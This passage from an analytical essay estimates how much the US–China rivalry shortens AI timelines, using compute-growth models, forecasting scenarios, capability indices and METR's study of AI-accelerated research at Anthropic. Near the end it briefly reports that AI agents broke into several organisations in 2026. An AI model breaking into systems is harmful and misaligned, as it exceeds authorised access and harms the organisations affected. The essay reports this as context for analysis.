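Here A is the quality of algorithms and E is the compute available for experiments. The positive number β describes how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ describes how much experiments help. In the long run, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth of compute. Halving compute growth therefore halves the growth of effective compute, so AGI takes twice as long.

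| With G = 3 and compute growing 5-fold | Algorithms improve 3-fold regardless | Algorithms improve 9-fold regardless | Algorithms improve 3-fold, but depend on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until AGI | 31 months | 22 months | 31 months |
| Delay if compute grew 4-fold instead | 3 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| Delay if the rivalry explains half of compute growth | 13 months | 6 months | 31 months |
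| Time saved by a single doubling | 3 months | 2 months | 5 months |

The true figure is probably between those in the first and last columns, because people also contribute to research. When Whitfill and colleagues added researchers to the model, halving compute growth slowed progress by about 45% rather than 50%.

Algorithms have been improving an estimated 3.5-fold or so a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. If algorithms improve regardless of compute, the 13 months saved by the rivalry would become 19 at the bottom of that range and 3 at the top. So even if we knew exactly how much compute the rivalry adds, our estimate of the time it saves could be off by a factor of six.

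### How much compute the rivalry would have to add

To bring AGI a whole year closer, the rivalry would have to make compute 15 times larger if algorithms improve 3-fold a year regardless of compute, and 5 times larger even if algorithms depend entirely on compute.

Federal money for AI and chips falls far short of that, at about 8% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026. Even if the government paid it all out in one year and all of it became extra compute for frontier models, it would bring advanced AI about ten days sooner, or 17 days if algorithmic progress depends on compute.

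Even the three-month case requires the rivalry to have a substantial effect. If compute grows 5-fold rather than 4-fold a year for two and a half years, developers end up with about 1.8 times as much. In the 13-month case, the rivalry would have to make compute nearly 8 times larger over the same period. That is hard to believe, because the companies already have strong reasons to expand. They have more customers than they can serve, and their American competitors would gladly take those customers.

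Federal help with permits and power usually saves time on only one data centre. Suppose a site that provides a tenth of a developer's compute opens a year early because the federal government wanted to beat China. If AGI arrives during that year, it arrives about two weeks sooner than it otherwise would have.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that compute can keep growing at the same rate. Frontier developers have increased their compute faster than world production has grown because they still use only a minority of the total. Epoch AI expects the top laboratories to take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total production. Total production grew 2.6-fold in the past year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If compute for frontier models grew only that fast, AGI would arrive almost ten months later in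 the example. The rivalry could then bring AGI sooner only by getting more chips made, which takes years.

Customers are already competing for a limited supply of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that supply is growing 3- to 4-fold a year while demand grows about 10-fold.

The formula also assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute brings AGI closer by the same amount. If returns diminish, each further step toward AGI takes more compute than the last, so AGI is further away and slower growth in compute delays it by more.

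Secrecy can cancel out the extra compute. If the rivalry in the first example also made researchers publish less or kept Chinese scientists out of American laboratories, algorithms might improve only 2.4-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow 12-fold a year, the same as without the rivalry.

But not all secrecy comes from the rivalry between states. When Anthropic redacted an outside assessment of its research in November 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said explaining what was driving its progress could give others a roadmap for going faster. He also called the information commercially sensitive, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both American and Chinese competitors could have used that roadmap.

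The biggest omission is AI that speeds up AI research. The research group Forethought considers whether systems that fully automate AI development could create dramatically better ones within months, even without more compute. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation could take months, but Forethought thinks more efficient algorithms might get around both obstacles. In that case, extra chips would save little time after automation. But if the rivalry brought automation forward by three months, the advances that followed would also arrive about three months sooner.

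### What a national project could do

Seven months after the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what such a project might achieve in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*. They assumed that the American government would pool the private sector's AI chips and that yearly investment would reach about $244 billion, or 0.8% of GDP, which was NASA's share at the peak of the Apollo programme.

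Berg and Ho calculated that by the end of 2027 the project could train a model with about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, roughly two years ahead of the trend. A run of that size might use the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days. These would need 7.4 GW of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could supply it by giving the project first claim on power from gas plants that companies were already planning to build.

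Little of this speedup comes from extra money, because $244 billion a year is in line with what American companies would spend on Nvidia's hardware anyway if existing trends continued. Pooling the companies' chips would by itself bring the largest training run forward by about a year. The rest of the speedup comes from using a larger share of those chips for one run and getting it enough power.

Getting two years of compute growth early doesn't by itself bring AGI two years closer, because progress also depends on better algorithms. If compute grows 5-fold a year, two years of growth is a 25-fold increase. Having that increase early saves about 14 months if algorithms keep improving at their usual 3-fold a year. It would save the full two years only if algorithms were also two years ahead of schedule, but a project that put most of its chips into one enormous run would have fewer left for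 the experiments that improve algorithms.

Berg and Ho also warn that much larger training runs take time to prepare, because developers first have to test their methods at smaller scales. If the government started the project because of a war over Taiwan, Nvidia might not be able to deliver the chips. Merging the companies would also end the competition between them, which has probably sped them up more than competition with China has.

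No such national project exists. The four largest spenders on AI plan to invest about three times Apollo's share of GDP in 2026. If the government added that share, $244 billion a year, total spending would rise by a third, which would save five or six weeks in the example. A national project would therefore have to save time mainly by pooling chips, which it would need to take from companies that are using them to serve customers.

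### What happens if compute growth slows

The government's money could matter more if private investors stopped providing theirs. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, reported in September 2025, to see what would happen if compute kept growing at about its usual pace until 2028 and then slowed. They measured progress by "time horizon", the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a skilled person.

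On the old trend, AI would complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability in 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033. If the required reliability is 80%, the delay is seven years. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth has slowed. Allowing for diminishing returns increases the delay even for week-long tasks, from two years to seven.

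If investors stopped funding AI companies in 2028 and the US government paid instead because it feared China, the rivalry could bring advanced AI years earlier rather than months earlier. But so far the companies have kept increasing their spending without that government funding.

The evidence for the model is limited. One test compared small and large versions of two families of open-weight language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same while the compute varies. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, which supports one part of the model. But the comparison couldn't test whether algorithms improve more slowly when researchers have less compute, and the long delays depend heavily on that assumption.

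The model also assumes that AI researchers cannot make rapid progress without more compute, an assumption that was easier to accept in 2025 than it is now.

### How forecasters treat the race

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts of AI development, included a Chinese crash programme in its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. In the scenario, China brings its AI companies together in one national effort in mid-2026. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that China would have about 12% of the world's AI compute, while the two or three largest companies would each have 15–20% by the end of 2027. So even after pooling all its compute, China would have somewhat less than one leading American company.

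By the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project had concluded that China hadn't started the national AI project described in the group's scenario, and estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. This suggests that AI can advance very quickly without a Chinese national project. It is only weak evidence about how much such a project would speed up progress, because the one in the scenario would have been just a few months old by then.

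The group now assumes in its forecasts that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government slowing it down. To predict when AI will replace human programmers, it extrapolates from how much AI speeds up programmers' work, the leading company's revenue, and how long a task AI can complete. The three methods gave similar dates, but none uses the rivalry as an input. The rivalry may be one reason to expect no government to intervene, but the forecast would be the same if governments stayed out for some other reason.

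In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, it would have arrived in 2030 without their intervention. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers think people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it.

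The two governments in the scenario hold companies back, which goes much further than ending their rivalry, so the scenario doesn't show that the race brings superintelligence ten years sooner.

Still, the scenario suggests that the rivalry could matter far more by preventing an agreement to delay AI than by increasing compute. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed to the scenario, the scenario's linchpin is joint regulation with China, because the American government has no control over the situation while the race continues. Suppose there would be a 10% chance of a ten-year delay if the governments weren't rivals, and no chance as things stand. The rivalry would then bring the average arrival date forward by a year, as much as if it had made compute 15 times larger, even if it hadn't funded any chips. The median date would hardly change, because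 even without the rivalry there would be no agreement in nine cases out of ten.

Some experts say the race affects their timelines. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) about when computers might become capable of subjective experience. Respondents' reasons included the prospect of a US–China AI race and US government actions that had shortened timelines. But they listed any reason that even one person mentioned, and didn't ask how many years the race might save. Respondents also mentioned other experts' timelines, so some may have been repeating a view rather than adding evidence for it.

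An effect of a few months would be hard to detect with surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that wording a question about the same level of AI differently can move the average answer by 10 to 15 years. They recommend asking how forecasts would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic conditions. For the rivalry, this would mean asking each forecaster for one date with it and another without it, while keeping competition between companies the same. The difference between the two dates would still be an opinion, but it would be much more informative than either date alone because it would directly estimate how much the rivalry changes the timing.

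### Whether progress has sped up

If the rivalry were speeding up AI, the effect might show up in tests of what models can do. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress on three of the four measures it examined.

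The timing doesn't suggest that the rivalry was responsible. Washington had been talking about an AI race for years by April 2024, and its sweeping export controls were 18 months old. DeepSeek R1, Trump's return to office and his promise of global dominance in AI all came later. According to Epoch AI, the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, so it didn't speed up noticeably after any of these events. This is not conclusive, because a data centre that a company orders out of fear of China may take two years to affect its models.

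Reasoning models are a better explanation. These models work through a problem step by step before answering, and developers improve them with reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The new method seems to account for most of the difference. It doesn't explain the exact timing, because the estimated speed-up began five months before the first release.

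Companies also had much more money to spend. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, report that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion a year during 2025. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to a yearly rate of almost $40 billion in late 2026. Anthropic could not have funded most of that rise without paying customers and investors who expected more customers.

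Trump also revoked Biden's executive order on AI and promised faster permits while the companies were adopting reasoning models and collecting this revenue. A chart of test scores can't show how much each of these contributed to the scores.

The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. The essay *General capability* notes that the distance between two scores on the index depends on the index's assumptions, much as a gain of 15 IQ points needn't mean the same thing at every level. A rise from 8 to 15 points a year therefore doesn't show that AI is improving almost twice as fast in any everyday sense.

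Even if the index had no other flaws, it might be too imprecise to show the effect of the rivalry. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4. At 15 points a year, that range covers more than five months of progress. A three-month speedup would raise the score by less than 4 points.

### A second speed-up

Progress seems to have accelerated again since then, at least at one company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI systems helping with the research, and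 was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason.

This counts against the idea that progress always keeps pace with compute, but METR ruled out only an increase in training compute, and Anthropic may also have had more compute for experiments. It counts more strongly against treating rapid progress as proof that the race with China is speeding up AI, since Anthropic was improving its models faster because of tools it had strong commercial reasons to build.

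The finding needs some caution. METR's researchers disagreed about parts of the analysis, and Anthropic's redactions kept them from publishing more detailed estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR admits, according to Globaia, that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. The result also depends partly on unreleased models. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

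If METR is right, the second column of the table describes Anthropic better than the first. Each doubling of compute would then save about two months instead of three, so extra spending prompted by the rivalry would speed up AI progress less than it did a year ago.

### A comparison that would isolate the rivalry

Nobody can observe a world that is identical except for the rivalry, so the closest practical substitute is to study an event that suddenly changes relations between the two governments and nothing else.

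The effect of the rivalry can't be isolated by looking at how companies responded to DeepSeek R1, because the model also suggested that good models needed fewer chips. The talks between Trump and Xi in 2026 have a similar problem, because they came just after AI agents had broken into several organisations and some companies had paused training. If AI companies had cut their budgets that autumn, nobody could have said whether friendlier relations or the break-ins were responsible.

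A better test would be an unexpected dispute over something unrelated to AI, such as a naval collision. Researchers could compare the spending plans companies announced just before and just after it. They could also check whether regulators sped up approvals for data centres more than for other large building projects. If neither changed, that would be evidence against the rivalry driving the spending, though a steady fear of China could still be driving it.

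Researchers could also study data centres on federal land, matching each site that the government sped up because of China with a similar private site and recording when each started running. They would then know how many months the government's help saved and how much compute arrived early. They would still have to establish that officials wouldn't have helped anyway to promote jobs or growth. So far, hardly any of these sites have opened.
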